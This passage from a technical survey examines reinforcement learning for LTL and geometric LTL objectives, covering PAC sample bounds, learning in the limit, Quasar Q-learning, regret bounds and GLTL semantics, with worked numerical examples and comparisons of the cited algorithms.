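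Yang and colleagues state that the same proof strategy applies to other reward schemes with fixed parameters, including the ζ construction. This can't be right for the version without discounting. At the junction, arriving home leads to infinitely many accepting transitions, so for every ζ, the probability of reaching the target state t equals the probability of getting home. A PAC algorithm for this reward would then also be a PAC algorithm for F home, and none exists. The scheme with two discount factors doesn't have this problem, because it also discounts the steps spent waiting.

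Even where a sample bound exists, it applies to the reward, not the formula. With the settings above, a PAC algorithm for the two-discount scheme could still reliably choose the wrong dock.

### Assumptions that restore a sample bound

In all of these proofs, some event is too rare for the learner to see in time. A sample bound can therefore exist if the learner is given limits on how rare or how late relevant events can be.

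*PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger, 2019) gives a PAC algorithm for reachability that requires only a lower bound on p_min, the smallest non-zero transition probability. Suppose the robot on the platform knows that p_min is at least 0.001. If a fall is possible, the probability of surviving n steps is at most 0.999ⁿ, which drops below 1% after 4,603 steps. If the robot is still standing by then, it can conclude with 99% confidence that the platform is safe.

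Palasamudram and colleagues describe a learner that estimates each transition probability as its observed frequency minus a margin of error. This leaves some probability unassigned. The learner counts it as failure when computing a lower bound on the chance of reaching the goal, and as success when computing an upper bound. The two bounds normally move closer together with more samples.

Loops can prevent this. If an agent can go back and forth between two rooms, each room's upper bound can stay at 1 just because the other's is 1. The learner therefore has to merge such a loop into a single state, but only once it is confident that it has seen every way out. If it knows p_min, it can calculate how many samples this takes.

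The resulting bound can still be enormous. Palasamudram and colleagues consider simulations that choose a random action with probability μ, and guarantee only that a single run includes a given relevant transition with probability at least (μ · p_min/|A|)^|S|. With ten states, two actions, μ = 0.5 and p_min = 0.1, this is about 10⁻¹⁶. The estimate is deliberately cautious, and methods can perform much better in practice. Ashok and colleagues report that earlier methods with PAC guarantees needed longer than the age of the universe for systems with a handful of states, while theirs often gave reasonably precise results within minutes.

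They also consider a learner that knows the graph of possible transitions. That knowledge alone can't give a sample bound independent of P. Suppose both exits from the junction can lead to either place. One action's exits lead home 90% of the time and the other's only 10% of the time, and the agent again doesn't know which is which. Both environments now have the same graph, but the agent still learns nothing until it has left the junction at least once, which takes 1/p steps on average. According to Alur and colleagues, an algorithm that Jie Fu and Ufuk Topcu published in 2014 assumes that the graph is known. Yang and colleagues add that its guarantee also depends on how long the environment takes to reach a steady state.

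*A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) instead measures time directly, using the ε-recurrence time T, which is roughly how long a finite run must be to show, with high probability, the recurrent behaviour of an infinite one. Its algorithm covers all ω-regular objectives and needs a number of samples polynomial in |S|, |A|, T, 1/ε and 1/η. At the junction, T must grow without limit as p tends to 0, because otherwise this bound would contradict the lower bound on N.

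For reachability, Palasamudram and colleagues also mention the expected conditional distance, which Jakub Svoboda and colleagues used in 2024. It is the average number of steps to the goal among the runs that reach it. A limit on this number is enough for PAC learning. If the successful runs of an optimal policy take D steps on average, at most a fraction ε of them take longer than D/ε steps. A deadline of D/ε steps therefore lowers the best satisfaction probability by at most ε, and tasks with a known deadline have PAC algorithms. For the slow action with q = 0.01, D is 101, so a deadline of 10,100 steps lowers that probability by at most one percentage point.

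A learner in an unknown environment cannot directly observe any of these quantities, and a wrong value invalidates the guarantee. If the robot assumes that p_min is at least 0.001 but the true risk of falling is 0.0001 per step, it survives the 4,603 test steps with probability 0.63. In that case, it concludes that the platform is safe and stays there until it falls.

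## Learning an optimal policy in the limit

A robot that has to assume a value for p_min can keep lowering it between restarts, and the value will eventually be low enough. Similarly, a discount factor γ that keeps rising towards 1 will eventually pass the environment's threshold, wherever that lies.

Alur and colleagues asked in their Open Problem 4 whether a learner can solve LTL objectives in the limit. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* shows that it can, for every ω-regular objective. The learner proposes policies π₁, π₂, …, and with probability 1 all but finitely many are optimal. This is compatible with the proof that no PAC algorithm exists, because the number of non-optimal policies may depend on P.

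### Raising the discount factor round by round

The algorithm of Le and colleagues works in rounds. In round k it calls an existing PAC algorithm for discounted reward with

discount factor γₖ = 1 − 1/k, tolerance εₖ = 1/k, failure probability δₖ = 1/k².

In round 100, for example, the PAC algorithm uses γ = 0.99 and returns a policy whose discounted value is within 0.01 of the best possible, with probability at least 0.9999. If the reward comes from a reward machine, the algorithm runs on the product of the environment and the machine.

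The proof first shows that successful rounds eventually return policies that are optimal for limit-average reward. For every memoryless policy, (1 − γ) times the discounted value tends to the limit average as γ tends to 1. For example, if a robot reaches the dock after 44 steps, then stays there and earns 1 per step, its limit average is 1. Its scaled discounted value is 0.01 for γ = 0.9, 0.64 for γ = 0.99 and 0.96 for γ = 0.999.

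There are finitely many deterministic memoryless policies, so there is a gap Δ > 0 between the best limit average and the next best. From some round on, every such policy's scaled discounted value is within Δ/4 of its limit average, and (1 − γₖ)εₖ is also at most Δ/4. Let V(π) be the discounted value in round k, and let π* be a policy with the best limit average. If round k succeeds, then

average(πₖ) ≥ (1 − γₖ)V(πₖ) − Δ/4 ≥ (1 − γₖ)(V(π*) − εₖ) − Δ/4 ≥ average(π*) − 3Δ/4.

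No policy has an average strictly between the best and the best minus Δ, so πₖ must be optimal. (The published proof ends with 4/3 · Δ, apparently a misprint for 3/4 · Δ. It also treats the set of memoryless policies as finite, which is true only of the deterministic ones.)

Le and colleagues use a Blackwell-optimal policy for π*, one that is optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1. They point out that the existence of a Blackwell discount factor isn't enough by itself. The learner doesn't know this factor, and after finitely many samples it has only a nearly optimal policy, so the tolerance has to shrink as well.

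The second part of the proof shows that, with probability 1, only finitely many rounds fail. Round k fails with probability at most 1/k², so the expected number of failures is at most 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, or about 1.64, and a finite expectation rules out infinitely many failures except with probability 0. A failure probability of 1/k would be too large, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, and independent rounds with exactly these failure probabilities would fail infinitely often with probability 1. With 1/k², the expected number of failures after round n is below 1/n, so the chance of any failure after round 1,000 is less than 0.1%.

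### Nine hundred rounds of the wrong answer

For example, suppose the quick action reaches the goal with probability 0.9, the slow action leaves the waiting state with probability q = 0.01 per step, and the reward comes from the two-state limit-average machine for reachability. The slow action has the higher discounted value only if γ exceeds 0.9/0.901, which first happens in round 902. Every successful round from 2 to 900 therefore wrongly returns the quick action. From round 902 on, every successful round returns the slow action, and the chance that at least one of these rounds fails is about 0.1%.

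The learner gets no warning of the change. A user who stops after 800 rounds has seen almost the same wrong answer every time. The theorem provides no stopping rule, and the proof that limit-average reward has no PAC algorithm means that none can be reliable for all P.

The algorithm, combined with the general reward machine, covers all ω-regular objectives. Differential Q-learning requires that the agent can recover from early mistakes, but the products with the general machine usually don't allow this. Le and colleagues describe their theorem as the first convergence proof for average reward without this assumption about the environment.

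Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz earlier proposed guessing ever larger values for the mixing time, roughly the time a policy needs to get close to its long-run average. This leads to a near-optimal policy for any fixed tolerance. Le and colleagues consider it unclear how to reach exact optimality this way, because the tolerance would have to shrink and the mixing time depends on the tolerance.

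They report no experiments. As written, the algorithm also starts every round from scratch, and they suggest reusing earlier estimates of the transition probabilities.

Learning in the limit doesn't require the exponentially large reward machine, although Le and colleagues don't discuss this. Under the scheme with two discount factors, each policy's value tends to its satisfaction probability as k grows if, for instance, 1 − γ_B = 1/k and 1 − γ = 1/k². A PAC algorithm can solve each round on the much smaller product with a Büchi automaton. The same argument about gaps and failures then shows that all but finitely many of the learned policies maximise the satisfaction probability. A learner that can change its reward between rounds therefore doesn't need a single reward that is faithful for every P.

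### Guessing the smallest probability

Palasamudram and colleagues avoid rewards altogether. Their algorithm for reachability builds on the PAC method that requires a known p_min, and replaces the known value with a series of guesses. In stage k, the guess for p_min, the tolerance and the failure probability are all 1/2ᵏ. Each stage has three steps:

1. The learner simulates many runs. At each step it follows the best policy from the previous stage or, with a fixed probability μ, picks a random action. A run ends at the goal or when the agent is probably stuck in a loop.
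2. As in the PAC method described earlier, it estimates the transition probabilities with a margin of error, merges end components and computes lower and upper bounds on the probability of reaching the goal. After n samples of an action, the margin is √(ln(2/δ_P)/(2n)), where δ_P is the permitted chance of an error. With δ_P = 0.01 and n = 10,000, the margin is about 0.016.
3. It picks the actions with the highest upper bounds. Inside a merged component, the policy goes to the state with the best exit and leaves from there.

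Once 1/2ᵏ is at most p_min, the PAC guarantee holds in every later stage, provided the stage has enough simulations. Once 1/2ᵏ is also smaller than the gap between the best policy and the next best, any policy within the tolerance is exactly optimal. The failure probabilities add up to 1, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail.

In the example, the gap is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 for every q above 0, so the tolerance is small enough from stage 4. The guess for p_min is right from stage 7 if q = 0.01. The table gives the point from which each algorithm returns the slow action unless a round or stage fails:

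| q | Le and colleagues | Palasamudram and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | round 92 | stage 4 |
| 0.01 | round 902 | stage 7 |
| 0.001 | round 9,002 | stage 10 |
| 0.0001 | round 90,002 | stage 14 |

These numbers don't show which algorithm is faster, because a stage can need far more samples than a round. The proof requires about 32 ln(2/δ_P) r² / (εₖ² pₖ²ʳ) samples of each relevant transition, where pₖ is the guess for p_min and r is a number of steps after which further waiting adds at most εₖ/4 to the chance of success. For q = 0.01 and stage 7, r is 622, and the formula gives a number with more than 2,600 digits.

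### How small the gap can be

If all transition probabilities are fractions, Palasamudram and colleagues can bound the gap from below. For each state and action, take the smallest common denominator of the transition probabilities, and let D be the largest of these denominators. The values of two deterministic memoryless policies are then either equal or at least

(2D)^(−2|A||S|) · 2^(−2|S|)

apart. The proof writes a policy's values as the solution of a system of linear equations with whole-number coefficients. By Cramer's rule, each value is a fraction whose denominator is the determinant of the system, and this determinant is at most (2D)^(|A||S|) · 2^|S|. Two different fractions with denominators of at most N differ by at least 1/N². The proof also assumes that every policy eventually reaches a final state.

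For the quick and slow actions with q = 0.01, there are four states and two actions, and D is 100. The bound is about 10⁻³⁹, while the true gap is 0.1. A learner relying on the bound would have to wait until stage 131 for the tolerance to become small enough. The bound is loose partly because it includes equations for actions that the policy never takes. The bound (2m)⁻²ⁿ, used earlier in connection with ζ, needs one equation per state and gives about 10⁻¹⁸ here.

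Palasamudram and colleagues write that the stage from which only optimal policies appear depends only on the gap. By their proof, it also depends on p_min, and in the example p_min is what delays the correct answer. The bound shows which properties of the environment slow learning, but a learner can't use it without knowing a good deal about P.

### Is the guarantee stronger?

The theorem from Le and colleagues states that, with probability 1, there is a round k₀ from which every policy is optimal for limit-average reward. Because the reward machine is faithful, these policies also maximise the satisfaction probability. Palasamudram and colleagues call their own guarantee significantly stronger, but they misread the earlier theorem as showing only that the policies' values approach the optimum.

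The two guarantees are equivalent for a learner that proposes only deterministic memoryless policies. Such policies have only finitely many values, so a sequence of values that converges to the best one must eventually equal it. The newer work does, however, explain when this happens in terms of p_min and the gap, and it provides an implementation.

It also directly covers only reachability. For other LTL objectives, the learner first has to find the accepting end components of the product, which depend on the support of P. A staged learner can find them using the transitions it has seen so far, which will eventually include every possible transition. If it uses the ζ construction instead, it has to raise ζ from stage to stage.

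### Policies settle long before the bounds do

Palasamudram and colleagues tested their algorithm on nine models from a standard collection of verification benchmarks, with ten trials each and a limit of 36 hours. The learned policy's success probability settled at a median of stage 2, and at stage 7 at the latest. The number of samples needed for it to settle ranged from 55 on the smallest model to 569 million on a model of a network protocol. On the largest model, which has 27,766 states, the learner had seen 3.9% of the states by the end.

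The bounds on the best probability took much longer to converge than the policy. For the dining philosophers, a classic model of processes competing for shared resources, the policy settled at stage 2, but the bounds began to close only around stage 16. A user who waits for the bounds to meet will therefore wait far longer than necessary, but stopping earlier leaves no proof that the policy is good.

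The theorem doesn't explain the early success, because at stage 2 the tolerance and the failure probability are both 1/4. The implementation also differs from the algorithm in the proof, because that algorithm requires an "astronomically large" number of simulations. The implementation uses a number that grows only with the square of k and with the number of states discovered so far, and it detects loops with a simple rule of thumb.

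### Q-learning without a discount factor

Both algorithms rely on estimates of the transition probabilities. Chang and Bansal developed Quasar, a version of Q-learning for reachability that needs no such estimates. It fixes the value of the goal at 1 and of every other final state at 0, and starts all other values at 0. After action a leads from s to s′, it computes

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

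This is ordinary Q-learning with γ = 1 and no rewards apart from the fixed final values. The usual convergence proof relies on γ < 1, because each exact update then shrinks the largest error by at least a factor of γ. With γ = 1, an update can leave the largest error unchanged.

Chang and Bansal replace γ with a property of the environment. They assume that there are no end components outside the final states, so every run ends with probability 1. Let T(s) be the longest expected time to reach a final state from s under any policy. Taking an action uses up one step, so the expected value of T at the next state is at most T(s) − 1. Now measure the error at s as a multiple of T(s). If this relative error is at most x everywhere, then after one exact update the error at s is at most x · (T(s) − 1). The relative error has therefore shrunk by at least the factor

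β = 1 − 1/T_max,

where T_max is the largest T(s). For the slow action with q = 0.01, T_max is 101 and β is about 0.990. Discounting with γ = 0.990 would make the agent choose the quick action, but β affects only the speed of learning and not the values that the algorithm learns. The learner doesn't need to know β either.

Quasar uses one random next state in place of the exact average. The resulting errors cancel out in the long run, and the estimates converge to the true values with probability 1, if the learner tries every action infinitely often and the step sizes α have an infinite sum but their squares have a finite one. Once every estimate's error is less than half the smallest gap in value between a best action and a worse one, the action with the highest estimate is always a best one. The policy that picks these actions is then exactly optimal. The policy used for exploration never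 becomes optimal because it keeps taking random actions.

This last step relies on the assumption about end components. Without it, a policy that always picks a highest-valued action could stay in a loop forever, as in the ζ construction.

### Convergence can take longer than anyone can wait

The theorem allows step sizes of 1/N, where N is the number of times the learner has tried the action. In the example, an unsuccessful step in the waiting state leaves the estimate unchanged, since the next state is the same state. A successful step multiplies the error by 1 − 1/N. The expected error after N steps is therefore

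(1 − q)(1 − q/2)(1 − q/3) ⋯ (1 − q/N),

which is roughly N^(−q). For q = 0.01, the expected estimate passes the quick action's 0.9 only after about 10¹⁰⁰ steps. With step sizes of 1/N^0.6, which the theorem also allows, about 80,000 steps are enough.

Chang and Bansal saw a similar problem in their experiments, which used 1/N. On a model whose goal is 76 steps from the start, the basic version had learned nothing about the starting state after 280 million samples, although every run reached the goal. Their improved version stores each run and updates in reverse order, so the value of the goal can spread along the whole path in one pass. They prove that this version also converges, which takes a separate argument because the reversed updates use values that already depend on later random events.

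They tested Quasar on the same nine models with five random seeds, and compared it with the staged algorithm. The table shows how many samples each method needed to bring the error in the starting state's value below 0.01 and keep it there:

| Benchmark | Best probability | Quasar, reverse updates | Staged algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| ij.3 | 1 | 5 | 28 million |
| rabin.3 | 1 | 7 | 930 million |
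| firewire | 1 | 215 | not within 36 hours |
| pacman | 0.551 | 10,000 | not within 36 hours |
| csma | 0.5 | 10 million | not within 36 hours |
| zeroconf | 0.00002 | 1 | not within 36 hours |

The large differences are weaker evidence about finding good policies than they seem. On three of the nine models (pacman, csma and zeroconf), Chang and Bansal merged the end components before learning began, which requires knowing the support of P. The staged algorithm has to discover these components itself.

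On six models the best probability is 1. Chang and Bansal explain the quick success there with a theorem about environments in which every reachable final state is a goal. Without end components, every policy in such an environment reaches a goal with probability 1, so every policy is optimal. This would also explain why the staged algorithm's policies settled so early on these models. On zeroconf, Quasar's final error equals the true value of 0.00002, which is the error an estimate of 0 would give, so the single sample in the table reflects the starting value. Only pacman and csma could test whether the methods distinguish good policies from bad ones.

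The comparison also measures errors in value, and for the staged algorithm it uses the midpoint between the two bounds as the estimate. These bounds converge long after the policy has stopped changing, so the comparison doesn't show that Quasar finds a good policy sooner.

Quasar also needs less memory, since it stores only one value and one counter for each state and action. For rabin.3, that is about 46,000 values, compared with 1.3 billion for a full table of transition probabilities. But only about 138,000 of these transitions can occur, so a model-based learner that stores only the transitions it has observed needs at most that many entries.

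### Limiting the total loss

Eventual optimality places no limit on how badly the learner does before it succeeds. Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani (2025), in *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Specifications*, bound the losses along the way. If v* is the best satisfaction probability and vₖ is that of the policy in episode k, the regret after K episodes is

R(K) = (v* − v₁) + (v* − v₂) + … + (v* − v_K).

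An algorithm is "regret-free" if its average shortfall per episode, R(K)/K, tends to 0. Their algorithm has regret of order √K, up to logarithmic factors, with a probability that the user can set arbitrarily close to 1. It needs a known lower bound on p_min.

The core algorithm handles reach-avoid objectives. Before each episode, it picks the plausible transition probabilities, given the data so far, under which the goal is easiest to reach, and then follows the best policy for them. If the policy does worse than predicted, the new data rule out some of the optimistic assumptions; otherwise, little is lost. The agent restarts whenever it visits a forbidden state, and the episode ends when it reaches the goal or a deadline passes. The deadlines grow only logarithmically with K, and the number of episodes that miss them grows like √K.

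For other LTL objectives, Majumdar and colleagues first learn the support of P, which they can do because they know a bound on p_min. They then treat the accepting maximal end components of the product as the goal and the others as forbidden. Their definition assumes that the agent can't leave a maximal end component. The car that should visit the petrol station once doesn't fit this assumption, because it can stop doing laps at any time. Its starting state lies in a non-accepting component but must not count as forbidden.

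A regret-free learner can go on making mistakes forever. For example, it could use a policy that always fails in episodes 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and an optimal policy in all others. Its regret after K episodes would be at most √K, so its average shortfall after 10,000 episodes would be at most 1%. Palasamudram and colleagues therefore call the regret-free guarantee significantly weaker than theirs. They are right about behavior in the limit, since a learner that proposes only finitely many suboptimal policies has a finite total regret. But nobody can say in advance how large this total will be, whereas the √K bound holds after any number of episodes.

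The bound is very loose, however. With four states, two actions, p_min = 0.01 and their confidence parameter δ set to 0.05, the published formulas guarantee an average shortfall below 0.1 only after about 10¹⁹ episodes. Most of that number comes from the worst-case estimate of the deadlines, which contains the factor 1/p_min^|S|, or 100 million. In their experiments on a small grid, the algorithm converged in fewer episodes than the PAC algorithm based on the ε-recurrence time.

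## Geometric LTL: operators that expire at random

The results so far keep the LTL formula fixed and look for a reward or learner that suits it. *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) instead changes the logic, giving every temporal operator a random time limit. A reward that doesn't depend on P can express any formula in this geometric LTL (GLTL), but a GLTL formula can favour different policies from the LTL formula it resembles.

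### A penalty that needs retuning

Littman and colleagues compare specifying a task to programming, where the environment is the input, the reward function is the program and the policy is the output. A good program should work on every input, but reward functions often don't, because the designer has to put a number on outcomes such as scuffing a wall, and the right number changes with the environment.

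In their example, an agent has to reach a goal without first entering a bad state, which in LTL is (¬bad) U goal. One action leads through a bad state for one step and then to the goal. The other reaches the goal just as fast and avoids bad states with probability 1 − p, but with probability p it ends in a bad state forever. The first action always violates the formula, so the second is the right choice for every p below 1.

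Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 on reaching the goal and −r for each step in a bad state, with γ = 0.8. Counting from the first step after the choice, the two actions are worth

first: −r + 0.8

second: 0.8(1 − p) − 5pr,

where 5 is 1/(1 − γ), the discounted length of an endless stay. The second action has the higher value only if r(1 − 5p) > 0.8p. For p = 0.1, the penalty must therefore exceed 0.16. It must exceed 0.48 for p = 0.15 and 3.04 for p = 0.19. From p = 0.2 onwards no penalty works, and a larger one makes the second action look even worse, because that action risks incurring it forever.

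A reward machine with two internal states has enough memory to solve this particular problem. It can give a reward of 1 at the goal only if no bad state has occurred, so the second action has the higher value for every p below 1. Littman and colleagues explain the benefit of memory as allowing a penalty for the first bad state only, but a fixed penalty of that kind would still fail for some p, because it would have to exceed 0.8p/(1 − p), which is 7.2 at p = 0.9.

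However, giving the reward function memory doesn't solve the problem of delay. No discounted reward machine is faithful even for plain reachability, because discounting gives a slow success less reward than a fast one. GLTL avoids this conflict by making speed part of the objective.

### Operators with a random time limit

Let θ be a number between 0 and 1, the expiry probability. At each step, the operator first checks the current label. If that doesn't settle the matter, the operator expires with probability θ and otherwise continues to the next step. (Littman and colleagues write μ for this probability in their construction, but in one example the same letter stands for the probability of continuing.) The three operators are:

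- F_θ b ("eventually b") holds if b becomes true before the operator expires.
- G_θ b ("always b") holds if b stays true until the operator expires.
- a U_θ b ("a until b") holds if b becomes true before the operator expires and a is true at every earlier step.

An operator checks 1/θ labels on average if nothing settles it sooner. Because operators expire at random, even a run with fixed labels has a probability of satisfying the formula. If b first becomes true at step n, counting from 0, then F_θ b holds with probability (1 − θ)ⁿ. If b first becomes false at step m, then G_θ b holds with probability 1 − (1 − θ)ᵐ. With θ = 0.01, a goal formula F_θ b holds with probability 0.904 if the robot reaches the goal at step 10, and 0.366 if it reaches the goal at step 100. If the robot first falls at step 100, a safety formula G_θ b holds with probability 0.634.

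The time limit follows a geometric distribution so that the automaton only has to track events, not elapsed time. The chance of expiry is the same at every step, whereas a fixed deadline of 100 steps would require the automaton to count to 100.

For these simple formulas, GLTL is equivalent to discounted reward with γ = 1 − θ. A single reward of 1 at step n has discounted value (1 − θ)ⁿ. The value of G_θ b is the discounted sum of a reward of θ for every step before the first violation.

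### From a formula to a reward

Littman and colleagues compile each formula into a small automaton with random transitions, which they call a specification MDP. It has an accepting and a rejecting final state. For a single proposition, it reads one label and moves to one of them. The automata for "eventually" and "always" have one further state, in which the formula is still undecided:

| Current label | F_θ b | G_θ b |
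|---|---|---|
| b is true | accept | accept with probability θ, otherwise continue |
| b is false | reject with probability θ, otherwise continue | reject |

The automaton for a U_θ b accepts if b is true and rejects if both a and b are false. If only a is true, it rejects with probability θ and otherwise continues.

Larger formulas combine these pieces:

- "Not" swaps the two final states.
- "And" runs two automata side by side. It rejects as soon as one rejects and accepts once both have accepted. "Or" follows from "and" and "not".
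- F_θ φ runs the automaton for φ and accepts as soon as it accepts. After any other step, F_θ expires with probability θ and rejects. If it doesn't expire and φ's automaton has just rejected, that automaton starts again.
- G_θ φ does the reverse. It rejects as soon as φ's automaton rejects, restarts it whenever it accepts, and accepts when G_θ itself expires.

The designer then combines this automaton with the environment, as in a product MDP. After each real step, the simulator reads the new label and tosses the coins that decide which operators expire. The agent gets a reward of 1 for entering the accepting state, and the run ends when it reaches either final state. This is a step-wise sampling-based reduction because the coin tosses don't depend on P.

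Each run has a total reward of 1 or 0, so a policy's expected total reward equals its probability of satisfying the compiled formula. The reduction is therefore faithful to that formula for every P. It needs no discount factor because the coin tosses end every run with probability 1.

For (¬bad) U_θ goal in the example above, the action through the bad state scores 0 and the other scores (1 − θ)²(1 − p). The second is better for every p below 1, with no penalty to tune. (The paper's text names the other action here, apparently by mistake.)

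### Two coloured grids

The paper's larger example is a five-by-five grid with coloured cells and the objective

(¬blue U_θ red) ∧ F_θ(red ∧ F_θ green).

The agent has to reach a red cell without entering a blue one, and then reach a green cell. It chooses one of four directions and moves in a different one with probability 0.02. Combining the 25 cells with the automaton gives 98 states.

In the first grid, the optimal policy goes to red and then to green, avoiding dangerous cells where it can. In the second, blue cells form a partial barrier between red and green. The agent walks around the barrier to reach red, but then crosses it to reach green, because blue is banned only until the agent reaches red. Littman and colleagues point out that a standard reward would have to make both red and green attractive, so the agent might stop at either.

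As a side effect of the restart rule, an agent that has reached red may have to visit it again before green counts. This happens when the inner "eventually green" expires before the outer operator does, because the automaton then restarts the inner formula.

These examples show that the compiled reward produces sensible behaviour, but they don't test learning. For both grids, the paper reports the optimal path of a solved MDP and gives no learning curves.

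### What "environment-independent" means

The title means that a designer can write one GLTL formula and use it in any environment with the same propositions. The formula mentions labels, not particular states, and its compiled automaton stays the same whatever P is. Yang and colleagues later formally defined this idea in their paper on continuous objectives. An "environment-generic" objective assigns a number to each sequence of labels, and a labelling function connects it to a particular environment.

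The right θ still depends on the environment. The time limit counts steps, and the same task takes more steps in a larger building or with a controller that makes decisions more often. In the earlier choice between a quick action that succeeds with probability 0.9 and a slow one that leaves the waiting state with probability 0.01 per step, the slow action is better under F_θ goal only if θ is below about 0.0011. This is the earlier condition on γ, written in terms of θ.

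Because F_θ b is a discounted reward with γ = 1 − θ, the impossibility theorem for discounted reward applies, and no fixed θ makes the reward faithful to the LTL formula F b in every environment. The reward is still faithful to the GLTL formula F_θ b.

### A small risk forever or a larger risk once

LTL and geometric LTL can evaluate the same policies very differently when the objective is safety. Suppose one policy keeps the robot on a ledge, where it falls with probability ε = 0.0001 at every step. Another policy makes the robot jump, which fails immediately with probability 0.05 and otherwise leaves it safe forever. Under the LTL formula G ¬fallen, the ledge policy satisfies the objective with probability 0 and the jump policy with probability 0.95.

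Under G_θ ¬fallen, expiry counts as success, just as reaching t did in the ζ construction. The value v of standing on the ledge therefore has the same formula as the dock at the top of the stairs, with θ in place of 1 − ζ:

v = θ / (θ + ε − θε).

With θ = 0.01, the ledge scores 0.990 and the jump scores 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.95, or about 0.951. GLTL therefore ranks the ledge higher, even though that policy is certain to fall eventually.

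Reducing θ brings the values closer to LTL's. For any policy and any of the three simple formulas, the GLTL value tends to the LTL satisfaction probability as θ tends to 0, because (1 − θ)ⁿ tends to 1 for every finite n. But the ranking changes only when θ is small enough. If the jump fails with probability ρ, it has the higher value when

θ < ε(1 − ρ) / (ρ(1 − ε)).

For ρ = 0.05, the numbers are:

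| Risk per step on the ledge (ε) | Ledge at θ = 0.01 | Ledge at θ = 0.001 | θ must be below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.503 | 0.091 | 0.19 |
| 0.001 | 0.910 | 0.500 | 0.019 |
| 0.0001 | 0.990 | 0.909 | 0.0019 |
| 0.00001 | 0.999 | 0.990 | 0.00019 |

The jump scores about 0.95 in both middle columns. As with ζ, the threshold depends on P, not just on its support.

GLTL's answer may be the more sensible one. A robot on the ledge lasts 10,000 steps on average, and many designers would accept that to avoid a 5% chance of falling immediately. Littman and colleagues call LTL "too unforgiving" for learning. On this view, θ is part of the task, and the designer can choose it from the length of the robot's mission without knowing P. The argument works for a delivery robot with a working life of a few thousand steps, but not for a designer who really means "never", which GLTL cannot express.

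The time limit also shows up in practice. Gopalan, Arumugam and colleagues (2018), in *Sequence-to-Sequence Language Grounding of Non-Markovian Task Specifications*, translated English commands into GLTL, which they chose because standard MDP planners can handle it. In one simulation, a robot had to keep scanning a table and put every block except the red ones into a bin. With a discount factor of 0.99, it left the red blocks alone at first but picked one up after about 5 to 10 blocks had appeared. Gopalan and colleagues attribute this to the formula's limited duration. Raising the discount factor would have extended it, but the robot would then have had to plan further ahead, which takes longer.

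If that factor corresponds to θ = 0.01, the geometric distribution makes short operator windows common, and 18% last 20 steps or fewer, even though the average of 100 steps seems like enough for ten blocks.

### Nested operators

The meaning of a single operator is clear, but it is less clear what happens in a nested formula such as G_θ F_θ charger if "always" expires while the robot is still on its way to the charger. In *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL*, Alur, Bastani and colleagues (2023) object that GLTL's semantics for nested operators is unclear. They instead use a logic with graded values, which Almagor, Boker and Kupferman (2014) introduced in *Discounting in LTL*.

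An appendix to the paper by Yang and colleagues supplies an exact definition. It turns a GLTL formula into an ordinary LTL formula with one additional proposition e for each operator, which is true whenever that operator's coin says "expire":

F_θ ψ becomes (¬e) U ψ

G_θ ψ becomes ψ U (ψ ∧ e)

ψ₁ U_θ ψ₂ becomes (ψ₁ ∧ ¬e) U ψ₂

The same rules apply to the formulas inside ψ. The coin tosses are independent. A run's value is the probability that its labels and the coin tosses together satisfy the resulting LTL formula.

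This definition settles the question, but its answer differs from that of the compiled automaton. When "always" expires with a visit to the charger still outstanding, the automaton accepts, because it has seen no failure so far. The definition with events also requires the outstanding visit to take place before the inner operator expires. The difference can be large. The table gives the value of G F charger in each version, with θ₁ for "always" and θ₂ for "eventually":

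| *charger* is true | LTL | Automaton, θ₁ = θ₂ = 0.01 | Events, θ₁ = θ₂ = 0.01 | Automaton, θ₁ = 0.01, θ₂ = 0.0001 | Events, θ₁ = 0.01, θ₂ = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At every step | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| At every second step | 1 | 0.663 | 0.663 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| Never | 0 | 0.497 | 0 | 0.990 | 0 |

For the last row, the automaton's value is θ₁(1 − θ₂)/(θ₁ + θ₂ − θ₁θ₂), the probability that "always" expires before "eventually". A robot that never goes near the charger therefore scores 0.990 if the inner time limit is much longer than the outer one. The objection to GLTL was valid for the original construction, and the later definition resolves it by changing what the formula means.

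The two versions also differ in what the agent can see. In the combined environment, the policy depends on the automaton's state, so the robot knows when an operator has expired. Suppose the charger stands in a puddle, one step away, and the objective is G_θ ¬wet ∧ F_θ charger with θ = 0.01 for both operators. The corresponding LTL formula cannot be satisfied. In the combined environment, the robot can wait until "always" has expired and then walk into the puddle. This strategy succeeds with probability 0.497.

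Under the definition with events, the robot's policy can observe only the environment, so the robot has to choose when to reach the charger without knowing whether either operator has expired. Reaching it at step n succeeds with probability (1 − 0.99ⁿ) · 0.99ⁿ, which is at most 0.25 and is highest at n = 69.

Nesting also complicates the limit. In the second row of the table, *charger* is true infinitely often, so the LTL value is 1. If both operators share one θ, the GLTL value tends to 2/3 as θ shrinks. Both time limits grow at the same rate, so there is always a substantial chance that the inner operator expires between two visits before the outer one ends. A gamble that parks the robot at the dock forever with probability 0.9, and otherwise keeps it away forever, would score close to 0.9, so GLTL would rank it above reliable shuttling for every sufficiently small shared θ.

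To recover LTL's values for this formula, the designer has to use the definition with events and make θ₂ shrink much faster than θ₁. In their earlier paper about which formulas have a sample bound, Yang and colleagues placed GLTL among the objectives that don't converge to LTL in a limit, or aren't known to, and left its learnability open.

### Why GLTL has a sample bound

LTL lacks PAC guarantees because arbitrarily rare events can decide whether a formula holds. Under GLTL, an event that is rare enough hardly affects the value. On the ledge, an error of 0.001 in the estimated risk changes the value of G_θ ¬fallen by less than 0.01 if θ = 0.1. In general, the value changes by at most (1 − θ)/θ times the error. Littman and colleagues give the looser factor 1/θ², but either factor shows that small errors in P have a limited effect on the value.

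Yang and colleagues proved that every GLTL formula, under the definition with events, has a PAC algorithm. Their general theorem reduces the proof to showing that the objective is uniformly continuous.

The proof uses a step at which all operators expire together. The labels up to that step determine the value of each innermost operator. The operators around it expire at the same step, so they don't depend on its later values. Repeating this argument outwards shows that no later label can change the value of the whole formula.

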